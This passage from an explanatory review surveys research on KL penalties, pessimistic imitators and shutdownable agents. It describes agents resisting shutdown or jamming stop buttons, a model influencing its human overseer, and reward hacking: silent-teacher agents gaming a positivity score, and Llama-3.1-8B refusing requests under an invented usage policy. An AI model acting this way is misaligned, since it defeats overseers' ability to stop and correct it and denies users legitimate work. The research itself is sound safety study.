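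Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting total variation distance, which is based on the absolute differences between two policies' probabilities, would be worse than limiting KL divergence. Under such a limit, only reward-maximizing actions can become more likely, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. Laidlaw and colleagues favor the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes rare behavior much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent always takes an action to which the base policy gives probability p, its KL divergence is log(1/p) and its chi-squared divergence is 1/p − 1. For p = 2⁻³⁰, the KL divergence is 20.8 and the chi-squared divergence is about a billion.

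A chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage a sudden switch to improbable behavior far more strongly than a KL penalty would. In Laidlaw and colleagues' test on a language model, it scored 16.94, slightly better than the KL penalty's 16.81. The base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty scored 9.16. They didn't test unprecedented events.

### The silent teacher

To test whether real imitators are open-minded in this way, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce.

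The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty on each token, but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a strategy that earned enough reward, the penalty no longer constrained it, and with a stronger penalty the agent never started learning. They therefore built a limit into the agent's network, so that its total divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed 10 or 20 nats. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, but discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

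The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counts as neutral, so it scored 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies. The agents with 10 nats used most of their KL budget trying to establish the same silence and succeeded only part of the time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once the transcript contained several silences, the base model assigned a higher probability to more of them.

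When the conversation was twice as long but the budget was unchanged, the agent gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token, because an agent that diverges once can change what the base model predicts from then on.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. The first number in each cell of the table is how often the model chose the conversation by the teacher named first.

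| Teachers compared | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats and base model | 11.3% and 88.7% | 4.0% and 96.0% |
| 10 nats and base model | 15.3% and 84.7% | 29.0% and 71.0% |
| 20 nats and 10 nats | 17.7% and 82.3% | 14.3% and 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep saying nothing to a student who wrote, "I didn't want to bother you," in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behavior than its divergence from the base model suggests. A LessWrong commenter compared the paper's result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier fail.

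The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent redirecting an imitator toward simple behavior while incurring a modest KL penalty. But silence is already simple, so the result doesn't confirm that near-optimal behavior is generally simple, as the theorem requires. The agent also created the unusual situation through its own silence instead of waiting for an unprecedented event, and nothing in the conversations resembled an off switch. Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

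### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the open-minded imitator with a pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The pessimistic imitator keeps a set of plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

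The table shows an example in which two models predict what a human operator would do when a supervisor reaches for the stop button.

| | Stop | Drive on | Jam the button | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 90% likely | 98% | 2% | 0% | n/a |
| Model B, 10% likely | 60% | 30% | 10% | n/a |
| Bayesian imitator | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1% | n/a |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 2% | 0% | 38% |

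An agent tied to the Bayesian imitator can jam the button every time with a KL penalty of 4.6 nats. The penalty is infinite for an agent tied to the pessimistic imitator, because one plausible model assigns zero probability to the operator jamming the button.

The imitator ranks its models by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. In the example, it keeps both models if α is 0.1 or less. If the true model of the people starts with weight w and α is less than δw, the imitator keeps the true model forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If w is one in a thousand, an α below one in 100,000 is enough for 99 percent confidence.

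As long as the true model is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people would, so any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the people. The paper summarizes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent may ask for help many times. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over all time is finite. The probability of asking therefore falls to zero, but the number of requests can keep growing. If the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), for example, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

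The design must also specify what an unfinished task is worth when the agent can't choose an action. Cohen and colleagues mention that giving the unfinished task a utility of zero would encourage the agent to act whenever possible. That could bring back an on-distribution drive, because the agent would have a reason to stay in situations where its models agree, which are mostly familiar ones, and to avoid a first encounter with a stop button. Cohen and colleagues recommend having people available to help, which would reduce this incentive if the task could then continue.

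Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a step toward doing so, but they are reluctant to endorse using one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

They also acknowledge that a ban on radically inhuman behavior could limit superhuman performance. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another questioned whether ordinary behavior is any harder to extrapolate than reward. A third replied that people can judge whether a system has cured malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps it took.

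### When unfamiliar states tighten the penalty

The theorem assumes that the imitator becomes less certain in new situations. Neural networks trained to imitate robot demonstrations can instead become more certain, as Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*.

The networks predict each action, such as the force on a joint, as a normal distribution with a mean and a variance. Training fits them to the demonstrations but doesn't make them uncertain elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, so the network was most confident in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

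If the agent's policy and the base policy have the same variance σ² and their means differ by x, the KL divergence is x²/(2σ²). A difference of 0.5 gives a divergence of 12.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats when it is 0.001. The gradient, which determines how strongly training pushes the agent back toward the base policy, also grows in proportion to 1/σ². Rudner and colleagues tested this with a base policy that achieved 60 percent of the best performance. As they lowered its variance from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed.

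For the warehouse robot, such a base policy might predict with near certainty that the robot will keep driving at its usual speed when a supervisor steps in front of it for the first time. The penalty would hold the robot to that prediction whatever the reward, so it might drive past the supervisor even without an incentive to stay on. If the network happened to predict braking, the penalty would make the robot easy to stop. The outcome therefore depends on the network's prediction for a situation outside its training data.

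This kind of penalty can also make unfamiliar situations unattractive. In the earlier example, where one action earns 5 points and β = 1, a situation is worth almost nothing if the base policy gives that action a one-in-a-million chance. Rudner and colleagues explain that a KL penalty discourages agents from exploring states where the base policy has low variance. An agent with an overconfident base policy may therefore behave as if it had an on-distribution drive.

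The proposed solution is to make the base policy a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With the Gaussian process's variance, the agent learned to open the door nearly every time. With the same predicted means but variance from neural-network methods, including some designed to estimate uncertainty, it succeeded at most 20 percent of the time. Preventing the variance from falling below about 0.01 wasn't enough.

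The Gaussian process helps because it lets the agent copy the demonstrations where they are informative and explore elsewhere. But this freedom to explore worries Cohen and colleagues. A well-calibrated base policy makes a robot better at learning, but it also gives the robot more room to pursue its reward when something new happens. Mixtral's behavior in the teacher experiment suggests that language models can behave more like the open-minded imitator than like Rudner and colleagues' overconfident networks.

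### KL penalties in language-model training

At the optimum, a KL penalty preserves the base policy's odds between equally rewarded responses. A language model that earns the same reward whether it accepts or ignores a stop request should therefore ignore it as often as its base model does. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether training preserves such odds, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the answer checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer.

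Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. After training with no KL penalty, the share fell to 2.5 percent when each problem accepted a different wrong answer. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16 percent but varied widely between runs. Tripling the learning rate raised the share to 60 percentage points above its starting level. The problems affect one another because they train the same weights. Each problem that accepts a wrong answer makes that answer more likely on the other problems, and each that rejects it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

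By the same mechanism, a habit of ignoring stop requests could spread if it were rewarded in many tasks, even if it earned no more reward than complying. A KL penalty would limit this, but the researchers conclude that "KL is not a free defense". When each problem had its own wrong answer, a penalty with β = 0.3 kept the share of wrong answers at its starting level, which was worse than training without the penalty, and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

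The KL penalty also had limited benefits in tests on larger models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models on scores from other models and left out the penalty because it didn't improve performance. One of their models, Llama-3.1-8B, learned a simple strategy that exploited the reward, as the teacher's silence did. It refused a request, invented a usage policy that forbade the request, and then declared the refusal appropriate. On a creative writing test, a model acting as judge chose its answers over those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time.

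In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) penalize large gradients instead of using a KL penalty. This steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when the policy changes slightly. They found that reward models were more accurate for such policies, and the method worked better than a KL penalty across their experiments. However, they don't show that it prevents an agent from settling on a stable strategy that the reward model scores wrongly.

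They also studied a method that keeps the KL penalty but resets its base policy during training. If each reset makes the current policy the new base, this could weaken the penalty's protection of an off switch. Suppose that resisting shutdown earns 2β more than complying and that training reaches the optimum between resets. A 1 percent chance of resisting would rise to 7 percent after the first round, 36 percent after the second and 80 percent after the third.

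In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all leading language models had a KL penalty, but this is no longer true of many agents that use tools. Lambert describes a test in which a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe for that agent had none. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the starting model. But researchers measured this closeness on the tasks they trained, so their results don't show what a model does when someone tries to stop it for the first time.

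## The view that self-preservation comes from rewards and goals

When a base policy does not clearly favor one response to a stop button, an agent trained with a KL penalty will tend toward whichever response earns more reward. Many safety researchers think that the reward, or whatever goal the agent learned from it, is the main cause of self-preservation in any case. A robot cannot deliver shelves while it is off, so a robot that pursues deliveries has a reason to stay on, whether or not its training penalized unfamiliar states. On this view, a penalty for departing from the training data matters only as one of the gains and losses from continuing to run.

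### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI predicts its world by Solomonoff induction. In some of its world-models, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions. In a world ν, the chance of dying after history h and action a is

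L(h,a) = 1 − Σₑ ν(e | h,a),

where the sum covers every possible next observation e. If a model gives the warehouse robot a 70 percent chance of seeing a clear aisle after its next move, a 20 percent chance of seeing a blocked one and no chance of seeing anything else, the chance of death is 10 percent.

Martin and colleagues prove that death in this sense is equivalent to a terminal state with zero reward. The agent adds up rewards weighted by their probabilities, and an observation that never arrives adds nothing to the sum. AIXI therefore behaves as though death had a reward of zero, although nobody specified that value and the agent has no explicit representation of death.

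Their next two theorems concern an agent that knows how its world works. If rewards are never negative and some available action has a value above zero, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

This is surprising because adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change an agent's preferences. Here the preference changes because the reward for death stays at zero while the others shift. If the designers subtracted the same amount from the reward for being dead, the agent's preference wouldn't change. An uncertainty penalty that outweighs the rewards and stops at shutdown can have the same effect as lowering every reward except the one for death.

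Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would want to die and would destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became dangerous. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts this design as one that doesn't resist shutdown. But Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, object that such an agent might misbehave on purpose to get switched off, or do serious harm to make sure nobody can switch it back on.

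### Survivors grow confident

An agent that has to learn about its world becomes more confident of survival the longer it lives. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a safe twin, which is the same except that the agent can't die there. Suppose the risky world has a 1 percent chance of killing the agent at each step, and the agent starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.99. After 500 steps, the agent thinks there is about a 0.7 percent chance that it is in the risky world, even if it is. It can't correct this error, because the only evidence that could do so is its own death. For AIXI, the estimated risk of death along the path it actually takes falls to zero, whatever the true risk.

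This confidence doesn't extend to actions the agent never tries. In another example, one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it would observe the same things whether or not the jump is deadly. Its survival is therefore no evidence either way, and it continues to believe that jumping might kill it.

A supervisor's stop button could resemble either case. A robot that works beside the supervisor for months without being stopped comes to think that a stop is unlikely, so it has less and less reason to guard against the button. A robot that has always kept its distance gets no such evidence, so it keeps its original estimate of the danger.

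### Imitators that loop or quit

The sign of the reward has the same effect in practical systems that learn from demonstrations. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier called the *discriminator* estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from an expert rather than the agent. The agent gets more reward for pairs with a higher D, which directly encourages it to stay close to the expert's data. Researchers convert D into a reward in several ways, and Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the choice can make an agent prolong its episodes or cut them short.

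One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative. Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with a world of two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second policy goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The best possible discriminator between these two policies gives the move from 1 to 2 a D of 1/2, the move to the goal a D of 2/3 and the move back a D of 0. With natural logarithms, the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If γ is 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The expert never made the move back, but it isn't penalized because rewards can't fall below zero, and it lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice.

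Another common reward formula, log D, is never positive. Every step therefore lowers the agent's total reward, however expert it looks, and the agent does best by ending the episode quickly. That suits a task with a deadline, but in a task like hopper, the quickest way to end the episode is to fall.

To separate the effect of the reward's sign from that of learning, Kostrikov and colleagues trained a hopper using a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave every pair a D of 0.5. With the first formula, every step earned the same positive reward. The hopper reached an episode reward of about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's and more than behavior cloning achieved. It used no demonstrations, so the data can't explain why it stayed up. In Li and colleagues' "survival instinct" experiments, by contrast, the reward can't explain the hopper's survival, because it stayed up despite losing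 a point per step.

A simulated robot arm had the reverse problem. It had to reach one of three blocks as fast as possible, or push one block next to another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets recorded 600 demonstrations, but an agent trained with the positive reward completely failed to imitate them. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behavior from the demonstrations. When D is 0.1, the agent gets −2.2 points per step, and agents often learned to end their episodes early to avoid such penalties.

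All these formulas implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues add a marker for "the episode is over" to the state and have the discriminator score that state too. If the agent ends its episodes just as the expert does, the discriminator can't distinguish the two, and D is 0.5 everywhere. The agent then gets the same reward of 0.69 per step after finishing as it does for continuing, so it gains nothing by stalling. With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations. Whether the agent stalls thus depends on the reward it gets after an episode ends.

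### Why most reward functions favor staying on

The argument about signs requires a specified reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what agents do across all possible reward functions. They assumed an agent that maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so only the states it ends up in matter.

A simple example is a robot that can end up in one of three states: at a charging dock, in a loading bay or switched off. Each state gives a fixed reward per step, and the robot goes to the state with the highest reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways, and being switched off has the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, the robot gets more reward by staying on.

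The proof works by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes the off state best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of another state where the agent can stay gives a reward function that makes the other state best. So for any set of rewards, at least as many rearrangements make staying on optimal as make shutting down optimal. The imbalance grows with the number of states where the agent can stay. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck at "game over", while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of final situations. Avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including most that have nothing to do with the game's score.

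Turner and colleagues connect this to power. They define a state's power as the best result the agent can achieve from that state, averaged over many possible rewards. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice of two resting places has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. They conclude that average-reward maximizers would generally prevent people from switching them off if they could.

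"Most" here means most rearrangements, each counted equally. Turner and colleagues' calculation treats the off state's reward as being as arbitrary as any other, so it includes cases where being off gives the highest reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the off state's reward is zero by convention, and designers choose only the other rewards. If those are all negative, Martin and colleagues' result applies and the agent seeks shutdown. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers are more likely to specify some reward functions than others, but add that it may still be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

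Turner later added a stronger caveat, which is that engineers reward a few observable features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, and most rearrangements of such an objective would be too complicated for anyone to write. Whether a realistic objective gives an agent a reason to survive depends on which features it rewards and how they are weighted. In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent rewarded for the resources it holds at the end has a reason to keep playing if any resource has a positive weight. If all the weights are negative, it learns to throw its resources away and then has no reason to avoid losing. Turner also now thinks it is a mistake to treat the reward as the agent's goal. Rewards change an agent's policy during training, but the trained agent need not pursue them.

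Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the results to many agents that don't behave optimally, as long as changing their objective can redirect them. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such theorems don't show that agents with widely different goals would seek power in dangerous ways. Even if agents tend to avoid shutdown, a catastrophe follows only if they think they must disempower humanity to do so.

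### When shutdown is a new situation

Training rules out many reward functions, so counting every possible one may be a poor guide to how trained agents behave. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only those in the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in the training states is optimal.

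One example comes from the platform game CoinRun, where an agent learned to pursue a goal that nobody intended. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so everything the agent did was compatible with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent still played well, but it ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar apply the same idea to an agent that first gets the chance to shut down in a situation unlike any in its training. They assume the agent can't get back to any training state from there, so training provides no information about the rewards for the states it can reach, including the off state. A goal that is compatible with training therefore stays compatible when those rewards are rearranged.

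For example, suppose a goal gives 5 points for shutting down and 0.4 points for each visit to an unfamiliar loading bay, which the robot can visit every ten steps. With γ = 0.99, all the future visits are together worth about 9.6 immediate ones, or 3.8 points. Shutting down gives 5 points once, which is more, so this goal favors shutdown. Swapping the two rewards makes the visits worth 48 points and shutdown worth 0.4, so the new goal favors staying on. If there are nine such bays, these swaps turn each goal that favors shutdown into nine different goals that don't, so at least 90 percent of the goals favor avoiding shutdown. With n bays, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

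The discount factor γ has to be high enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single reward. With γ = 0.9, all future visits to the bay are together worth only about 0.6 of an immediate visit, and the proof no longer applies to that bay.

The other assumptions also matter. Krakovna and Kramar require rewards that are never negative. If the robot lost 1 point for shutting down and 2 for each visit to the bay, it would prefer shutdown both before and after the rewards were swapped. Krakovna and Kramar also count the reward for shutdown once, whereas Turner and colleagues' off state gives a reward on every step. If shutdown gave 5 points per step and the bay 1 point per visit, shutdown would still be worth more after a swap, at 100 points to the bay's 48.

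Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that training selects a compatible goal at random. Both goals in CoinRun are simple, but a random assignment of rewards to thousands of unseen states would usually follow no rule. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications they would like others to examine.

In their setting, the learned goal gives the robot a motive to stay on, but a penalty for leaving the data could make the robot easier to switch off. Everything the robot can reach is unfamiliar, so it incurs the penalty on every step it keeps running. If the penalty is 0.5 points per step and stops at shutdown, running forever loses the robot 50 points, which is more than the 48 points it could earn from the bay.

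### Preferences only between lives of the same length

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an earlier model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows how hard it is to design a goal that makes an agent neither avoid shutdown nor seek it. In the model, an agent can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents pressing if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and presses the button if it expects to achieve more by shutting down. It leaves the button alone only if the two options are exactly balanced, and any small improvement to either one destroys that balance. Philosophers disagree about one of the assumptions, that agents plan backward from their last decision.

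Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes avoiding the problem by training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer making ten paperclips in an hour to making five, but would have no preference between making ten in an hour and a thousand in a day. Under Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

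People have similar gaps in their preferences. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. A single utility score for each flavor can't represent this pattern, so the theorems that assume complete preferences don't apply to it.

Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between long and short lives won't give anything up to make one length more likely. He calls this property *neutrality*. It is his answer to the concern that an agent that chooses randomly between lengths might resist shutdown half the time. In the real world, he says, no action guarantees a particular length, so every option is a gamble over the same possible lengths. The agent is like a person who doesn't mind which flavor a prize wheel selects and so won't pay a dollar to bias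 the wheel. The table shows his example of an agent that wants paperclips.

| | Chance of early shutdown | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down later | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes its average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting uses up resources worth one paperclip, which leaves the agent with fewer paperclips at either length, so the neutral agent always allows shutdown. Thornley expects resistance to use up some resources in almost every real situation.

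Thornley discusses two kinds of exception. A neutral agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. People can guard against this by having several buttons. An agent might also take successful resistance as evidence of its own power. If it expected to make 10 paperclips after resisting and surviving, neither option in the table would be better for both lengths. Under a stronger condition that Thornley derives, the agent adds up the utilities for the different lengths and ignores their probabilities. It would then resist, because resisting gives 0 + 10 and not resisting gives only 1 + 3. Thornley thinks such an agent would resist only feebly, since succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power.

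### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested a way to train such agents in small grid worlds. In their main example, a run lasts four moves, or eight if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown. The best coin it can reach in a short run is worth 2, and the best in a long run is worth 3. An agent trained in the usual way learns to press the button every time.

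Their method groups runs into series. It divides the value of the coins by the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so that a perfect short run and a perfect long run both score 1. It then multiplies the score by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, a second run as long as the first earns 0.95 for perfect play, and one of the other length earns 1.05. The agent can't remember earlier runs or tell which run it is in, so it can't take turns between the lengths. In a series of two runs, it does best by pressing the button half the time.

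After 2,048 series of 64 runs each, the agents had learned to vary the length of their runs and to collect the best coins for whichever length they chose. They didn't need many more runs than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behavior generalizes. They trained neural-network agents in 976 grid worlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them in 200 worlds with new layouts. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the problem and tested it on 1,000 others with more valuable coins. In the table, usefulness is the share of the best possible reward that the agent gets for the length it chooses. Neutrality measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, with 1 meaning an even split between two lengths.

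| | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new method | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

The new method made agents more useful in unfamiliar grid worlds, which Cullen and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that choosing randomly keeps agents from memorizing the training layouts.

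The language model also received 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer. Doing so had a higher expected reward but reduced oversight, while leaving the overseer alone brought more reward for any given length. The ordinary model influenced the overseer 91 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the model trained with the new method.

The drop is large, but a neutral agent should never have influenced the overseer. The new model's 47 percent is close to the 44 percent of test problems in which it pressed the delay button, so it may have carried over a habit of choosing at random. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of neutrality under uncertainty to future work.

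### Whether a penalty would disturb neutrality

A constant penalty per step wouldn't affect an agent that already has these preferences. The agent compares only trajectories of the same length, and the penalty lowers the value of each of them by the same amount.

A penalty on unfamiliarity could change a neutral agent's choice, because two trajectories of the same length can differ in how familiar they are. In the paperclip example, suppose that waiting for a supervisor to press the button is unfamiliar and carries a penalty equal to two paperclips, while resisting consists of ordinary driving. Allowing shutdown is then worth −1 if shutdown comes early and 1 if it comes later, compared with 0 and 2 for resisting. Resisting is now better for both lengths, so a neutral agent resists every time. Neutrality about length therefore doesn't protect against a drive to stay on-distribution when complying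 is less familiar than resisting. If resisting were the unfamiliar option, the penalty would strengthen the agent's preference for allowing shutdown.

A constant penalty can also interfere during training, before the agent has acquired the preferences. In the main grid world, a long run lasts four more steps than a short one. If a separate penalty of 0.01 per step is added to the scores described above, the best policy for a series of two runs presses the delay button about 31 percent of the time instead of 50. At about 0.03 per step, it never presses the button.

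Designers could avoid this by subtracting the penalty from the coins and then dividing by the best possible total for that length, so that a perfect run of either length scores 1 again. But the best total must stay positive. If penalties brought it down to −1, a worse run with a total of −2 would score 2, and training would favor the worse run. The sign of the reward would then determine whether the agent learned to do its task, just as it determined whether Martin and colleagues' agent sought death.

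A single penalty at the end of each run, if it is the same for short and long runs, doesn't affect the choice between them unless later penalties count for less. Thornley, Roman and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95 per step. A final penalty of 0.2 would then count as 0.16 after four steps and 0.13 after eight, and the best policy for two runs would press the delay button about 64 percent of the time. With a final penalty of 1, it would press the button every time.

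Cullen and colleagues mention that a KL penalty toward a randomizing base policy might also produce neutrality. If the base policy chose each run length half the time and both lengths earned the same score, the optimal policy would keep the even split. But with unadjusted coin values of 2 for the shorter run and 3 for the longer one, it would choose the longer run 73 percent of the time with β = 1 and 99 percent of the time with β = 0.2. The penalty would therefore preserve neutrality only if the designers had already removed the reward for staying on longer.

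## How shutdown appears in the data, and what unseen outcomes are worth

A penalty on unfamiliarity can lead an agent to accept shutdown, delay it, or sabotage the off switch, depending on which of these responses its training data contain.

### Three responses to a stop button

Suppose ten steps remain in the warehouse robot's shift when a supervisor tells it to stop. It can comply and stay off for all ten steps. It can delay by finishing its round, which takes five steps, and then parking at its dock as it does every evening. Or it can tamper by jamming the stop button and running for all ten steps.

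If the robot earns 1 point for each step it runs and nothing while it is off or parked, then complying earns 0 points, delaying earns 5 and tampering earns 10. If it instead loses 1 point for each step it runs, perhaps because the engineers deduct points for electricity use, the totals are 0, −5 and −10. The robot also loses 20 points for choosing any response that its logs don't contain. The table shows what it does with four different sets of logs, and lists the values of complying, delaying and tampering in that order.

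| Responses in the logs | Running earns points | Running costs points |
|---|---|---|
| Comply and delay | Delays (0, 5, −10) | Complies (0, −5, −30) |
| Comply only | Complies (0, −15, −10) | Complies (0, −25, −30) |
| Delay only | Delays (−20, 5, −10) | Delays (−20, −5, −30) |
| None of the three | Tampers (−20, −15, −10) | Complies (−20, −25, −30) |

Without the penalty, the robot would tamper whenever running earned it points and comply whenever running lost it points. The penalty's effect is clearest when running loses points and the logs contain only delays. The robot then gives up 5 points to keep running. Its reward favors stopping, so the penalty alone makes it avoid shutdown.

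When the logs contain only compliance and running earns points, the penalty has the opposite effect, and a robot that would otherwise have tampered to earn 10 points complies and earns none. If the logs contain none of the three responses, the penalty lowers their values equally, so the robot chooses the one with the highest reward. If the logs contain both compliance and delay, the penalty prevents tampering but doesn't affect the choice between complying and delaying.

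Much of the disagreement about pessimism comes from different assumptions about the data. Li and colleagues found a drive to survive in agents whose data contained many ways to carry on and no acceptable way to stop. Cohen and Hutter argue that pessimism protects the off switch from tampering that has never happened before. Both claims can be true of the same robot, which might never jam its off button but always finish its round before shutting down.

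### Recorded stops that count as unseen

A robot can treat compliance as unseen even if its logs contain hundreds of stops. This can happen if each recording ends when the supervisor presses the button. A pessimistic algorithm such as PEVI then gives whatever follows the lowest possible value, as it did at the lava in the grid world. In the warehouse example, complying would be worth −20 instead of 0, and logs with both compliance and delay would have the same effect as logs with only delay.

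Engineers can avoid this by marking the stop as a terminal state, which keeps the value of complying at 0. They can also treat the stop as an arbitrary cut in the recording and estimate what the robot would have earned by continuing. The table compares the three treatments for logs that contain both compliance and delay.

| Treatment of the stop | Value of complying if running earns points | Value of complying if running costs points | What the robot does |
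|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal state | 0 | 0 | Delays if running earns points, complies if it costs points |
| Cut, with what follows unknown | −20 | −20 | Delays in both cases |
| Cut, valued as if the robot had finished its round | 5 | −5 | Has no preference between complying and delaying |

The last treatment works only if the final recorded state resembles a state in the middle of other logs, such as a running robot at the same junction. If the final state shows the motors off, no log continues from it, and a pessimistic algorithm may again assign it the lowest value. Recording one extra step could therefore make the robot avoid being stopped when it otherwise wouldn't.

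### How software marks an ending

Gymnasium is a software library that supplies simulated environments for reinforcement learning. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways an episode can end. *Termination* happens when the agent reaches a particular state, such as completing the task or falling. *Truncation* happens when time runs out, although the episode could have continued. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that a time limit keeps an agent from wandering in circles forever.

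They illustrate the difference with a car race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If the finish is a truncation, the agent has to drive as though the race will continue, so it is slower but safer near the end.

Gymnasium's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, reported both kinds of ending with a single signal called "done". The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes the resulting mistakes as a common problem. The foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, gives the correction in its *Gym Migration Guide*. The old update set the target for a state's value to

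r + γ(1 − done) V(s′),

and the new one sets it to

r + γ(1 − terminated) V(s′).

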